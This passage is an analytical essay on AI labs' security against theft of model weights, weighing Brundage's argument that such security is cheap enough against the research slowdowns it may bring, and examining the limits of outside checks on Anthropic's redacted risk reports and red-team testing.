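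Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, makes that case in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written soon after the release of GPT-4.5 in early 2025. He begins with the reasons for pessimism. Attackers need to succeed only once, AI systems depend on software and hardware from many suppliers, and researchers work faster when they can share information. He also wrote that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, and that a security measure would be untenable if it slowed research by 50% or drove researchers to a rival.

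How much this matters depends on the size of the slowdown. Suppose that a lab leads an otherwise equal competitor by *L* months, and that security slows its progress by a fraction *s*. The competitor catches up after

*L*/*s* months

A lab with a three-month lead would lose it in six months if security slowed its work by 50%, but in five years if the slowdown were 5%. The dispute is largely about which of these figures is closer to the effect of good security.

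Brundage thinks that protecting the weights can be fairly cheap because few people need to handle them. He compares weights to the internet's most important cryptographic keys, which companies keep in vaults even though billions of people rely on them. He would give up on protecting most research ideas, since an employee can remember an idea and leave with it. Governments could also share the cost by funding secure software that every lab can use.

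The comparison with keys is helpful, but it understates how hard model weights are to protect. A key is tiny and can stay inside one special device, while a lab has to copy a leading model onto thousands of chips in several data centres. Brundage also acknowledges that confidential computing did not yet work at that scale when he wrote.

Ladish and Thiergart are more worried about the expense and delay that security would bring, but mainly security against states. Ladish guessed that SL5 might take a third of an AI company's budget, while ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to get labs to SL3. Thiergart warned that the strict separation of information common in US government programmes would slow research too much. Anthropic also doubted, in May 2026, that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it was planning to run some models in isolated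 environments soon.

Labs can defend against extortion groups with less disruption to their work. Anthropic said in 2025 that its extra code reviews had not significantly slowed its engineers. Its 2026 effort was more disruptive because product teams stopped work on most new features, but most of the teams returned to that work within a few months. A lab that had built these protections earlier might have avoided some of the interruption. On this evidence, Brundage is probably right about such thieves, and DePue's account explains why labs took so long to act.

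### What outsiders cannot check

A lab has good reason to keep some details of its security secret, because thieves can also read its risk reports. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how strong its defences are. Six of Anthropic's ten caveats are redacted, so a reader cannot know whether those six describe a few old machines or a serious gap.

Anthropic requires a full outside review of a risk report only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, can also ask for a review, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report. Anthropic also commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, not whether they worked. At least 200 employees can read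 the unredacted reports, and staff can report violations anonymously. These are real checks, but they rely on people whose pay depends on the company.

Labs also hire outside teams to attack their systems but rarely publish the results. Even if a team made 20 independent attempts to steal a model and all of them failed, the true chance of success could still be as high as 14% per attempt, because an attacker with a 14% chance would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. To reveal much about how well a lab would resist extortion groups, the tests would also have to include bribery, but a company can hardly offer its own engineers real money to betray it without damaging their trust.
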